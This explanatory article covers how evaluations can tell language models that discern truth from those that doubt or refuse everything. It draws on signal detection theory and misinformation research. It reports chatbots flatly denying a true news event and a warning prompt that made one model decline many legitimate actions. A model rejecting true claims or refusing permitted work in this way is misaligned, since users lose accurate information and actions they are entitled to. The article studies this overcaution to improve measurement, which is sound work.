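# Telling truth discernment from blanket skepticism in evaluations of language models

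## What separates a discerning model from one that doubts everything

Truthfulness evaluations measure how often a language model produces or accepts false statements. A model can do well because it tells true claims from false ones, which psychologists who study misinformation call discernment. It can also do well by rejecting nearly every claim (blanket skepticism) or declining to answer nearly every question (blanket refusal). A model that does either seldom repeats falsehoods, but it is of little use to anyone who wants to learn something true. An evaluation that contains only false claims, or that counts refusals as successes, cannot distinguish it from a discerning model.

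Chatbots showed this difference on 3 January 2026, when US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Shortly before 9 am Eastern time, hours after the raid, the magazine WIRED asked the free default versions of several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes WIRED's report at length. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and blamed the user's confusion on sensational headlines and social media misinformation. The AI search service Perplexity replied that the premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records". By WIRED's account, Anthropic's chatbot Claude also had no record of the event at first, but then searched the web and corrected itself. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also noted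 that Claude and Google had not got the news wrong.

WIRED attributed the denials to old training data, which for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) offers a different explanation. When researchers at Columbia's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. The model probably wasn't retrained in two days, so the researchers suspect the routing system that decides when to search. (Perplexity told WIRED that its own system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and may have used less computing power on it.) If the researchers are right, ChatGPT's denial did not depend on anything that had happened on 3 January. ChatGPT would presumably have given the same reply about a hoax, and the reply would have been correct.

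Hoaxes also spread that morning. Viral photographs showed Maduro under armed guard at an airfield, and EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* traced some of them to Google's image tools. Dirga (2026), in *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos*, found more fakes. If an evaluator had built a test that day from the fakes alone, a chatbot that denied everything about the capture would have scored full marks, and one that looked things up could at best have matched it. Adding a single question about whether the capture had happened would have separated them.

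Tests made only of falsehoods are fairly common. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test in which the US broadcaster and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. It has the same form as WIRED's question about Maduro, except that the premise is false. On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. They may well have done so by checking sources, since all of them had web access and some explained where a rumour came from. But a chatbot that challenged every premise would also have done well, and because none of the 30 questions had a true premise, the results fit either explanation.

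An older NewsGuard audit was even more lenient, because its "No Misinformation" category included both chatbots that debunked a claim and chatbots that avoided responding. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes its recurring audit as focused on provably false claims. This design is sensible for measuring how much propaganda chatbots pass on, but poor for testing whether they know what is true.

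Models also wrongly reject true claims and genuine material, and these errors turn up when somebody records them. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about claims it was about to check and logged 39 major errors in five months. In most of them, the model accepted a fake or a false caption. However, one Gemini model insisted that genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, and repeated this after the fact-check appeared. The clip was circulating with a wrong caption, so some doubt was warranted, but the model doubted the footage instead of the caption. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, corrected one mistake about Zohran Mamdani and then denied that he was mayor of New York. The small number of wrongful denials is weak evidence of how common they are, because Full Fact mostly asked about dubious material.

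### Four models and two hundred claims

Four imaginary models each judge 100 true claims and 100 false ones. The denier labels every claim false, the accepter labels every claim true, and the abstainer always answers "I don't know". The discerner labels most claims correctly, but it labels some true claims false and some false claims true.

| Model | False claims caught (called false) | True claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
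|---|---|---|---|
| Denier | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Abstainer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Accepter | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Discerner | 85% | 90% | 87.5% |

On the false claims alone, the denier beats the discerner by 15 points. If the evaluator checks only whether a model repeated a falsehood, the abstainer also scores 100%, and the discerner drops to third place. Yet the denier, the abstainer and the accepter each follow a constant strategy, giving the same response to every item, so nobody can learn from their responses which claims are true.

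Overall accuracy is a better guide, but only when the set has equal numbers of true and false claims. With 180 false claims and 20 true ones, the denier scores 90% by rejecting everything, while the discerner gets 171 of the 200 right, or 85.5%. Even in a balanced set, accuracy doesn't show whether a model's mistakes are false claims it accepted or true ones it rejected. A model that rejects 95% of false claims and accepts 60% of true ones has an accuracy of 77.5%. So does a model that rejects 75% of false claims and accepts 80% of true ones, though the two would behave quite differently in use.

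*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tests models on yes/no questions and reports the lower of a model's accuracy on questions whose answer is yes and its accuracy on those whose answer is no. This avoids relying on the average, which can look respectable even when a model is near perfect on one kind and near zero on the other. Under the same rule, the discerner in the table scores 85% and the other three score zero.

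### Discernment and response bias

The table mixes two properties that can vary separately. Discernment, also called sensitivity, is how well a person or model separates true claims from false ones, regardless of general caution. Response bias is a general tendency to accept or reject claims, whether or not they are true. The denier and the accepter have opposite biases, but neither has any discernment. Psychologists measure discernment as d′ and bias as c.

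A person can tell true news from false and still lean toward doubt. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), a review of 67 experimental articles, found that participants rated true news as more accurate than false news, but were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. Greater skepticism can also come without better discernment. In *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, students with a more open-minded thinking style gave lower reliability ratings to both false and true news. If the study had shown them only false headlines, their lower ratings would have looked like better discernment.

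In language models, the bias can be towards a particular word rather than towards agreeing or disagreeing. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared questions that asked "do you agree" with questions that asked "do you disagree". In English, models leaned towards answering "no" to both, which meant disagreeing in the first case and agreeing in the second. On the probability-operator benchmark, by contrast, some models leaned strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". Many rejections are therefore not enough to show that a model is skeptical, since it may just favour one word.

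### Two test formats

Most truthfulness tests use one of two formats. In a verdict test, the evaluator states a claim and the model judges it true or false, so the model can err by accepting a falsehood or rejecting a truth. In a question test, the evaluator asks for a fact and the model may answer or abstain, so it can err by giving a false answer or declining a question it could have answered. A model that doubts everything rejects truths and declines answerable questions, and a test made only of false claims or unanswerable questions cannot detect either error.

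*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tests for both errors with a multiple-choice version of the question test. Each question on Arctic science comes in two forms, both with the option to abstain. One form includes the correct answer. The other replaces it with another wrong answer, so abstaining is the only correct response. The paper calls the two errors "false abstention" and "false commitment". A model that always abstained would score perfectly on the second form but fail every question in the first.

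*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a stress test of 100 questions where abstaining is always right. The score is therefore just the abstention rate, and the paper describes the result as a measure of how reliably a system can be made to abstain. On a separate set that included answerable questions, two of its models wrongly abstained on 10% of those.

Questions with a built-in premise, such as WIRED's about Maduro, belong partly to both formats, because the model has to judge the premise before it can answer. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on same-day news with web search switched on. The best four answered more than 90% of well-formed multiple-choice questions correctly, which suggests that chatbots that search don't usually deny fresh news. When the questions contained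 subtle false premises, models that had scored 88–96% fell to 19–70%. The chatbot that was best at detecting false premises caught 80% of them but ranked second in giving correct answers. The most accurate chatbot caught 59% but made up for it with better retrieval. A chatbot can therefore correctly reject a false premise and still not give the user the fact they wanted.

### Abstention, accuracy and hallucination

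An abstention is a response that gives no answer, such as "I don't know". *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) instructs an automatic grader to also count responses that express high uncertainty, make assumptions or point out problems in the user's question. Under this broader definition, Perplexity's reply about Maduro might count as an abstention, although it confidently made a false claim. To detect blanket doubt, evaluations need separate labels for "I don't know" and "that is false".

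Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so an abstention counts the same as a wrong answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines a hallucination as a plausible but false statement generated by a language model. A model can be more accurate than another and still make far more errors, as OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show. Its older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate but gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

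If gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini are about equally knowledgeable, their scores allow a rough check of whether the newer model was discerning or just declined more often. Had gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions at random, it would have answered about 12 in every 100 correctly, half of o4-mini's total. It answered 22 correctly. On that assumption, most of the answers it withheld would have been wrong, as expected of a discerning model.

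The hallucination rate alone could not have shown this, since a model that never answers has a rate of zero. The rate also depends on which questions are counted. Errors by gpt-5-thinking-mini make up 26% of all questions, the figure OpenAI reports, but 54% of the questions the model attempted.

*KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge about people, places and other entities, includes a similar pair of models. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave descriptions that matched the entity in 38.8% of cases, but Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 58.7%. The hallucination rates differ because Llama declined roughly 31% of the questions and Gemma under 3%. Llama may have been better at declining questions it would have got wrong. But these figures cannot rule out that it could have answered more questions correctly than Gemma and declined some of those.

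### When caution is the right choice

OpenAI argues that errors are worse than abstentions, and few would disagree when an error could mean a wrong drug dose or a fraudulent payment. A cautious model can therefore be the right one to deploy even if it discerns no better than a bolder one, but it is a mistake to treat its caution as knowledge.

Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, tested whether making models more cautious also stops them from taking legitimate actions. They wrote 196 false notices asking for things like payments or login details, and paired each with a legitimate notice from the same fictional organisation. Five models rated each notice for credibility and then received a request to act on it with simulated tools. A short warning about misinformation cut the harmful actions of Google's Gemini-3.6-Flash from 29% to 7%, but also cut its legitimate actions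 from 89% to 48%. In Gemma-2-27B, another Google model, the warning reduced harmful actions from 72% to 52% and legitimate ones only from 99% to 92%.

If the evaluation had used only false notices, the two models would have appeared to improve about equally, with drops of 22 and 20 points. With legitimate notices included, the gap between good and bad actions grew from 27 points to 40 for Gemma but shrank from 60 to 41 for Gemini. Gemini's credibility ratings separated the two kinds of notice better after the warning, but it mostly just acted less often.

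Whether the warning is worth giving to Gemini depends on the stakes and on how common false notices are. If half of all notices are false, the warning blocks about two legitimate actions for every harmful one it prevents, which a bank might gladly accept. If one in ten is false, then among 1,000 notices it prevents 22 harmful actions and blocks about 370 legitimate ones. A harmful action would then have to do roughly 17 times as much damage as blocking a legitimate one for the warning to be worthwhile.

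## Computing discernment and bias from true and false verdicts

Signal detection theory describes statistically how an observer sorts uncertain evidence into two categories. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as whether a listener had heard a faint tone, and later applied it to memory, medical diagnosis and jury decisions. In *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, Batailler, Brannon and colleagues applied it to news and argued that earlier research had mixed up people's ability to tell real news from fake with their readiness to call any news fake.

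The same method works for a model's verdicts, and *GeoContext* (2026) applies it to models that read images and check a claimed location. The calculation needs only H, the share of true claims that the model accepts as true, and F, the share of false claims that it accepts as true.

### From impressions to verdicts

The theory assumes that each claim produces a weak or strong impression of truth. (In a language model, this might be the probability of answering "true", but the calculation doesn't require observing it.) True claims produce stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap because some truths sound unlikely and some falsehoods sound plausible. The model accepts every claim whose impression is above a cutoff, which psychologists call the criterion, and rejects the rest.

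In the simplest version, impressions of true claims and of false claims follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. Discernment, d′, is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. Bias, c, is how far the cutoff lies from the midpoint between the averages. A positive c means the cutoff is on the true side of the midpoint, so the model is skeptical, while a negative c means the model is credulous.

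The formulas follow from this picture. If the midpoint is zero, true claims average d′/2 and false claims average −d′/2. The average true claim therefore lies d′/2 − c standard deviations above the cutoff. The function z converts a proportion into this kind of distance: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. So:

z(H) = d′/2 − c

z(F) = −d′/2 − c

Subtracting the lower line from the upper gives d′ = z(H) − z(F). Adding them gives −2c, so c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists the commands for common software. In Excel, the function for z is NORMSINV.

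When d′ is zero, the model accepts true and false claims equally often. On a test with equal numbers of each, a model can reach at most 69% accuracy with a d′ of 1, 84% with a d′ of 2 and 93% with a d′ of 3. Participants in the first study of *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* averaged a d′ of 0.52.

### Two models with nearly equal discernment

Suppose two models each judge 100 true claims and 100 false ones. Model A is cautious and Model B accepts much more.

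| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted (H) | 60% | 85% |
| False claims accepted (F) | 10% | 30% |
| z(H) | 0.25 | 1.04 |
| z(F) | −1.28 | −0.52 |
| d′ = z(H) − z(F) | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] | +0.51 | −0.26 |

A and B have almost the same discernment. Their d′ values differ by 0.03, which is well within sampling error because each has a standard error of about 0.2 with 100 claims of each kind. If A kept its d′ but adopted B's cutoff, it would accept about 85% of true claims and 30% of false ones, as B does. But on a test made only of false claims, A would score 90% and B 70%, and most readers would conclude that A is much better at spotting falsehoods. On a test made only of true claims, B would lead by 25 points.

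This analysis assumes that the cutoff (c) can move while discernment (d′) stays the same. *Represented but misread* (2026) found roughly this when it asked language models which texts were AI-written. Raising the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80% moved c by 1.19 on average and d′ by only 0.14. In a third of the comparisons, c did not move at all because the model gave nearly every text the same answer. Since a sentence in the prompt can shift c this far, c depends on both the model and the prompt, and evaluators should report the prompt with it.

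### The ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows every combination of H and F that is possible at a given level of discernment. It is plotted in a square with F along the bottom and H up the side, both running from 0 to 1. The denier from the previous section, which calls everything false, is in the bottom-left corner, the accepter is in the top-right, and a perfect model would be in the top-left. Along the diagonal from the denier to the accepter, H equals F and there is no discernment.

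If d′ stays fixed while the cutoff moves from very strict to very lax, the model's position moves from the denier's corner to the accepter's along a curve that bows above the diagonal. The larger d′ is, the deeper the bow. Models A and B lie on almost the same curve, with A closer to the denier's corner.

The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen true claim makes a stronger impression than a randomly chosen false one. It is 0.5 for a model with no discernment and 1 for one with perfect discernment. Under the assumptions above, AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ converts a distance back into a proportion. The AUC is between 0.86 and 0.87 for both A and B.

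### The dispute over difference scores

Many researchers measure discernment more simply, as H − F. In *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) urge researchers to test true and false items together. They argue that because true news is far more common than false news, an intervention that makes people doubt everything could do more harm than good. They note that past work usually defines discernment as the average rating of true items minus that of false items, which is H − F when the ratings are yes/no verdicts. They recommend making discernment the main outcome and also examining the two averages separately.

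Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2024), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, agree that researchers need both kinds of item, but object to the subtraction because the result depends on the cutoff. A model with a d′ of 1.54, close to that of A and B, shows the problem (the differences come from unrounded rates):

| Cutoff c | H | F | H − F |
|---|---|---|---|
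| 0 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

Discernment is the same in every row, but the difference score, H − F, falls by more than half as the model becomes more skeptical. This happens because H − F is the height of the ROC curve above the diagonal, which is greatest in the middle and falls to zero at both corners.

Accuracy has the same fault even on a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, because it then equals ½ + (H − F)/2. Of the two models that tied at 77.5% in the previous section, the more skeptical one is more discerning, with a d′ of 1.90 compared with 1.52 for the other.

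Rating scales make the problem worse. A scale from 1 to 7 has six cutoffs, and the difference between the mean ratings of true and false items is the sum of H − F at all six. Higham and colleagues kept d′ at 1 and moved only the cutoffs. With the cutoffs spread evenly around the midpoint, the mean difference was 0.997. Shifting them towards skepticism raised it to 1.184. Bunching them near the midpoint, so that most ratings were 1 or 7, raised it to 2.180. The AUC varied by only 0.019. They found the same pattern in real data on *Bad News*, a game meant to teach players to resist fake news, where the mean difference improved but the AUC did not.

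The misinformation warning that Kanaan, Lee and colleagues gave to Gemma-2-27B shows how this can mislead an evaluator. The warning widened the gap between legitimate and harmful actions from 27 points to 40, but with legitimate actions counted as hits, d′ fell from 1.74 to 1.35. The fall may be due to chance, because Gemma's initial hit rate of 99% is so close to the ceiling, but nothing here suggests better discernment. Gemma began with a very lax cutoff, and the warning moved it towards the middle. That shift alone would have widened the gap to about 50 points if d′ had stayed at 1.74.

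H − F shows how much more often a model accepts truths than falsehoods at its present cutoff, which is still useful to anyone deploying the model with a fixed prompt. As Guay and colleagues note, it gives equal weight to believing a truth and disbelieving a falsehood, and researchers who disagree with that weighting can change it. H − F is less suitable for deciding whether a model has become more discerning or only more skeptical. Wixted (2026) also argues in *Signal Detection Theory* that every accuracy measure built from one pair of H and F implies some theory of how the observer decides, whether or not the researcher states it.

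In practice, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Guay and colleagues ask researchers to report results for true and false items separately, and if the verdicts are yes/no, anyone can calculate d′ and c from those results.

### Rates of 0% and 100%

The formulas fail for the models that matter most here. The denier has H = 0 and F = 0, and z(0) is minus infinity. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of claims accepted and 1 to the total number of claims, separately for true and false claims. With 100 true and 100 false claims, the denier's corrected rates are both 0.5/101, or about 0.005, and z(0.005) is about −2.6. So d′ = −2.6 − (−2.6) = 0 and c = +2.6, which correctly describes a model with no discernment and extreme skepticism. The accepter gets a d′ of 0 and a c of −2.6.

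The value of c for such a model depends on the size of the test. It would be about +2.0 with 20 claims of each kind and about +3.3 with 1,000 of each, even though the model behaves the same way in both tests.

The 1/(2N) rule changes only extreme rates, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of claims of that kind. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) compared this rule with the log-linear correction in simulations, with 10,000 runs for each combination of d′, cutoff and number of trials. The log-linear correction was usually less biased and always underestimated d′, while the 1/(2N) rule could overestimate or underestimate it. Advocates of the log-linear correction apply it to every model, including those without extreme rates, so that all scores are treated the same way.

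Neither rule makes up for a badly designed test. In one of Hautus's simulations, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average d′ estimate of only 0.56 from 100 trials for an observer with a true d′ of 1 and a very lax cutoff. By symmetry, a very strict cutoff would cause the same error, so an evaluator could mistake a discerning but highly skeptical model for one with little discernment.

Chance can also make a model that rejects nearly every claim look discerning. If a model accepts three of 100 true claims and none of 100 false ones, its corrected d′ is about 0.76, but that value depends on only three verdicts and has a standard error over 0.5. Wixted recommends fixing the procedure first, since extreme rates often mean that the task is too easy, has too few trials or pushes people towards one answer. For a language model, that could mean adding claims or rewording the prompt.

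### When d′ moves with the cutoff

d′ is independent of the cutoff only if both sets of impressions are normally distributed with equal standard deviations. Suppose instead that false claims average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while true claims average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5, perhaps because they range from famous facts to obscure ones. With the cutoff at 0.5, H is 0.75, F is 0.31 and d′ is 1.17. With the cutoff at 2, H is 0.37, F is 0.02 and d′ is 1.67. The model has only become more skeptical, but the formula credits it with more discernment. This is the fault that critics find in H − F, and a single pair of yes/no rates cannot reveal it.

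Ratings can show whether the standard deviations are equal. If a model rates each claim from 1 to 7, the evaluator can treat every step on the scale as a possible cutoff. Counting only ratings of 7 as acceptances gives one pair of H and F, counting 6 and 7 gives another, and continuing down the scale gives six pairs that trace out the ROC curve. The calculation uses only the order of the ratings. If the evaluator plots z(H) against z(F), equal standard deviations produce a straight line with a slope of 1. In the example above, the slope would be 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

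Two common scores for such data are d_a and the AUC. d_a is the distance between the averages divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. In the example, it is about 1.18 wherever the cutoff lies. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) calculates d_a from the probabilities that language models give to correct and incorrect answers. An evaluator can estimate the AUC by joining the points with straight lines and measuring the area beneath them. This requires no assumption about the distributions, but it tends to underestimate the area because the curve bulges above the lines between points. For the evenly spread ratings that Higham and colleagues modelled, the estimate is about 0.74, against a true area of 0.76.

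Evaluators can use both ratings and verdicts. *Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart* used a scale from 0 to 9, counted 5 and above as a "true" verdict, and calculated the AUC from the whole scale. In *A Signal Detection Theory Approach for Predicting Immunity*, Barajas and John asked people to call each headline true or false and then rate their confidence. With either design, evaluators can calculate c from the verdicts and plot a curve from the ratings. A later section applies such curves to models' confidence in their answers.

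Another option is to show the model one true and one false claim together and ask which is true. This requires no cutoff, so the share of correct choices measures discernment directly, provided the model doesn't favour whichever claim comes first. Presenting each pair in both orders will show whether it does. However, this format cannot measure skepticism.

Pooling claims across topics creates a different error. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) separates people's overall cutoff from myside bias, a tendency to accept claims that fit one's own views. A model's cutoff might likewise vary, making it strict about medicine and lax about sport. If its d′ is 1.54 on both topics but c is +1 on medicine and −1 on sport, pooling equal numbers of claims from each gives H = 0.69, F = 0.31 and a d′ of 0.97. The pooled c is zero, which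 hides both biases. Calculating d′ and c separately for each topic avoids these errors, if each topic has enough claims.

### Reversed signals and signs

Papers define these measures differently, so evaluators need to check the definitions before comparing published values. Papers most often differ in what they count as the signal, the kind of item the observer is trying to detect. Here the signal is a true claim, and a hit means accepting one. Batailler and colleagues describe a hit in their introduction as correctly identifying fake news, but their equations count correctly accepting real news as a hit. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same formulas to language models and defines a hit as acting when the model should act.

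Treating false claims instead of true ones as the signal leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c. A hit then means calling a false claim false, so Model A has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.40. Its d′ is still 1.53, but its c becomes −0.51, and a reader who expects positive values to mean skepticism would mistake the model for a credulous one. Some authors also omit the minus sign from the formula for c, which likewise reverses its sign.

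The z function also has two conventions, with opposite signs. The online tutorial *Signal Detection* uses the less common one, so it correctly writes d′ as z(F) − z(H) instead of z(H) − z(F). For a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30, both conventions give 1.81, but using Excel's NORMSINV in the tutorial's formula would give −1.81.

Some measures of bias can fail to reveal blanket skepticism. *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?* (Schemer, Tulin and Hameleers, 2026) reports absolute response bias, which measures the strength of a bias but not its direction, so a skeptical model and a credulous one can get the same score. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* uses ln β, which equals c multiplied by d′. The denier's d′ is zero, so its ln β is also zero, which normally means no bias.

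Evaluators also need a rule for unsure answers. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) tested whether people could recognise AI teammates and counted "not sure" as neither an AI nor a human verdict. If an evaluator drops such answers from a truthfulness test, a model can raise its d′ by declining to judge the hard claims, so the evaluator should report the share of claims the model judged alongside the score.

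A reader can quickly check a paper's conventions by putting the denier's corrected rates through its bias formula. A negative result means that the formula uses the opposite sign convention, and a zero means that the measure cannot detect blanket skepticism.

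## What misinformation studies found once they tested true news as well

People are generally fairly good at telling true news from false, but slightly too skeptical. Pfänder and Altay pooled 303 results from 194,438 participants in 40 countries, nearly all of whom rated both true headlines and headlines that fact-checkers had found false. They reported effect sizes as d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, which is not the same as d′. The gap between ratings of true and false news was large (d = 1.12), and the lean towards doubt was small (d = 0.32).

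To measure that lean, they compared how far the average rating for each kind of news was from the ideal. On a scale from 0 for false to 1 for true, true news averaged 0.60 and false news 0.36. The error was therefore 0.40 for true news and 0.36 for false news, and the difference of 0.04 counts as skepticism. Because the calculation uses average ratings, critics' objections to difference scores apply to it, but Pfänder and Altay found the same pattern with d′ and c in the studies whose raw data they had.

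Participants rated true news higher in 298 of the 303 results, but about a third of the results showed no lean towards doubt, or a lean towards belief. The lean varied with how researchers asked. It was 0.51 in studies with a four-point scale, 0.22 in those with yes/no answers and close to zero in those with a seven-point scale. Headlines shown with a picture and an opening line drew more doubt (0.56) than bare headlines (0.23). These comparisons are between different studies, so something else may explain them, but they are a reason not to assume that skepticism is a fixed trait that any test will reveal.

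### A stricter cutoff for unwelcome claims

Politics made a bigger difference. In 31 samples, researchers had sorted the headlines by whether they suited each participant's political views. The skepticism score was 0.58 for headlines that didn't suit those views and −0.20, not clearly different from zero, for headlines that did. Discernment was about the same for both. Participants doubted news they disliked, whether or not it was true, but were not especially gullible about news they liked.

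Gawronski and colleagues count this myside bias as a third reason why people believe false claims, besides poor discernment and a generally lax cutoff. The bias equals c for uncongenial claims minus c for congenial ones. Suppose someone judged congenial claims as Model B did in the previous section, and uncongenial claims as the more cautious Model A did. Their discernment would be almost equal for both kinds of claim, but c would be −0.26 for congenial claims and +0.51 for uncongenial ones, a myside bias of 0.77.

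To detect this, a test needs congenial and uncongenial claims, with true and false examples of each. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, recommend that design for every study of an intervention. They also describe an experiment in which American Democrats and Republicans were good at judging whether political claims were true. The participants had a much higher cutoff for sharing a claim than for believing it, but they were still as likely to share false claims as true ones.

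Careful thinking does not reliably remove political bias. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) combined 31 studies and found that more analytical people were better at telling true news from false, but also more strongly favoured news that matched their politics.

### Doubting real conspiracies

Someone who disbelieves every conspiracy theory can do well on a test unless it includes conspiracies that happened. In *To Believe or Not to Believe in Conspiracy Claims?*, Tagand, Muller and colleagues (2026) asked 331 French-speaking and 576 English-speaking adults about both warranted and unwarranted conspiracy claims. People low in conspiracy mentality, a general readiness to suspect secret plots, believed less in conspiracies and underestimated how common they are, but they were better at telling warranted claims from unwarranted ones than people high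 in conspiracy mentality.

However, the link between doubt and discernment may depend on which claims are tested. In surveys in Germany and the UK that used eight plausible and eight implausible conspiracy theories, conspiracy mentality mainly predicted response bias, while discernment was associated with knowledge of the news media and open-minded thinking.

### Warnings that lowered belief in true claims

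In autumn 2022, researchers tested three common remedies for misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two mock Facebook posts with fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation. Each remedy had two versions, and a control group received none. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true claims and two invented ones on a four-point scale.

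In the United States, five of the six versions lowered belief in the false claims by 0.14 to 0.37 points, and four lowered belief in the true ones by 0.10 to 0.13 points. In Poland, only the fact-checks reduced belief in the false claims, while four versions reduced belief in the true ones. The effects in Hong Kong were not statistically significant. When the researchers surveyed the Americans again a week later, all the effects had disappeared.

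Both versions of the fact-check widened the gap between belief in true and false claims. One of them lowered American participants' belief in the false claims by 0.35 points and in the true ones by 0.11. None of the other remedies widened the gap in either country, and one kind of news coverage narrowed it in Poland. The researchers compared average ratings, which cannot fully separate a change in discernment from a change in bias. *Helping people spot misinformation*, by the psychologist Tom Stafford, mistakenly cites the experiments as a signal detection analysis that found a change in bias and not in discernment. Five claims are also very few to generalise from.

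### The dispute over inoculation games

*Bad News* is a browser game in which the player poses as a producer of fake news, gathers followers and learns six tricks, such as impersonating people and spreading conspiracy theories. Its designers compare it to a vaccine because it exposes players to a weak dose of misinformation, which is meant to help them resist stronger doses later. *Go Viral!* is a similar but shorter game about COVID-19. Early studies found that players rated fake headlines as less reliable after playing.

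Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed the data from five papers on the two games. One of the five had not reported its ratings of true headlines, and another had left them out of its main analysis. The table gives some of the results. Its bias score, B″D, runs from −1 to +1, and positive values mean skepticism.

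| Group (number of people) | AUC before and after | Bias before and after |
|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, online players (13,564) | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, +0.04 |
| *Bad News*, 2020 experiment (96) | 0.73, 0.75 | +0.07, +0.24 |
| Control group, same experiment (102) | 0.70, 0.71 | +0.03, +0.07 |
| *Bad News*, 2021 experiment (58) | 0.88, 0.88 | −0.16, +0.14 |
| Control group, same experiment (60) | 0.87, 0.86 | −0.21, −0.14 |
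| *Go Viral!*, 2021 experiment (151) | 0.86, 0.89 | +0.05, +0.21 |
| Control group, same experiment (235) | 0.84, 0.86 | +0.08, +0.11 |

In the two smaller *Bad News* experiments, players became more skeptical but not measurably more discerning. The *Go Viral!* players did become more discerning, but their control group improved almost as much, so the game was probably not the main reason.

The 13,564 online players also improved slightly, but there was no control group. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham suspect that the choice of headlines explains the improvement. The original researchers had invented the three false headlines, but the two true ones had been so widely reported that players rated them near the top of the scale before playing. People still accept such obvious truths when they apply a stricter cutoff, so the test could hardly have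 shown whether greater skepticism also made players doubt true news.

A study of 1,002 people in India found a larger gain in discernment, with an effect size of 0.45. All participants rated the same set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the study with 150 Indian participants and gave about half of them the two sets in reverse order. The AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after, and bias did not change significantly either. Participants who saw the sets in the original order did not improve, so easier headlines may not fully explain the earlier result. With 150 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

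Four other teams repeated the 2020 experiment with more true tweets than the original. Playing the game again reduced belief in false tweets, but it reduced belief in true tweets by as much or nearly as much.

The inoculation researchers replied with a much larger analysis, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026), which covered 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more skeptical overall. Stafford says the analysis moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works, but he notes that all the data came from the group's own studies. If those studies used fake news with unrealistically clear signs of being false, participants could have learned the signs without getting better at judging real news, and adding more studies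 of the same kind would not correct that.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They combined the individual answers of 30,530 people in 30 experiments on prebunking, which means warning people before they meet misinformation. Inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter but no more discerning, as did writing letters to older relatives or acquaintances about misinformation. Reminders to think about accuracy changed neither how discerning people were nor how strict they were.

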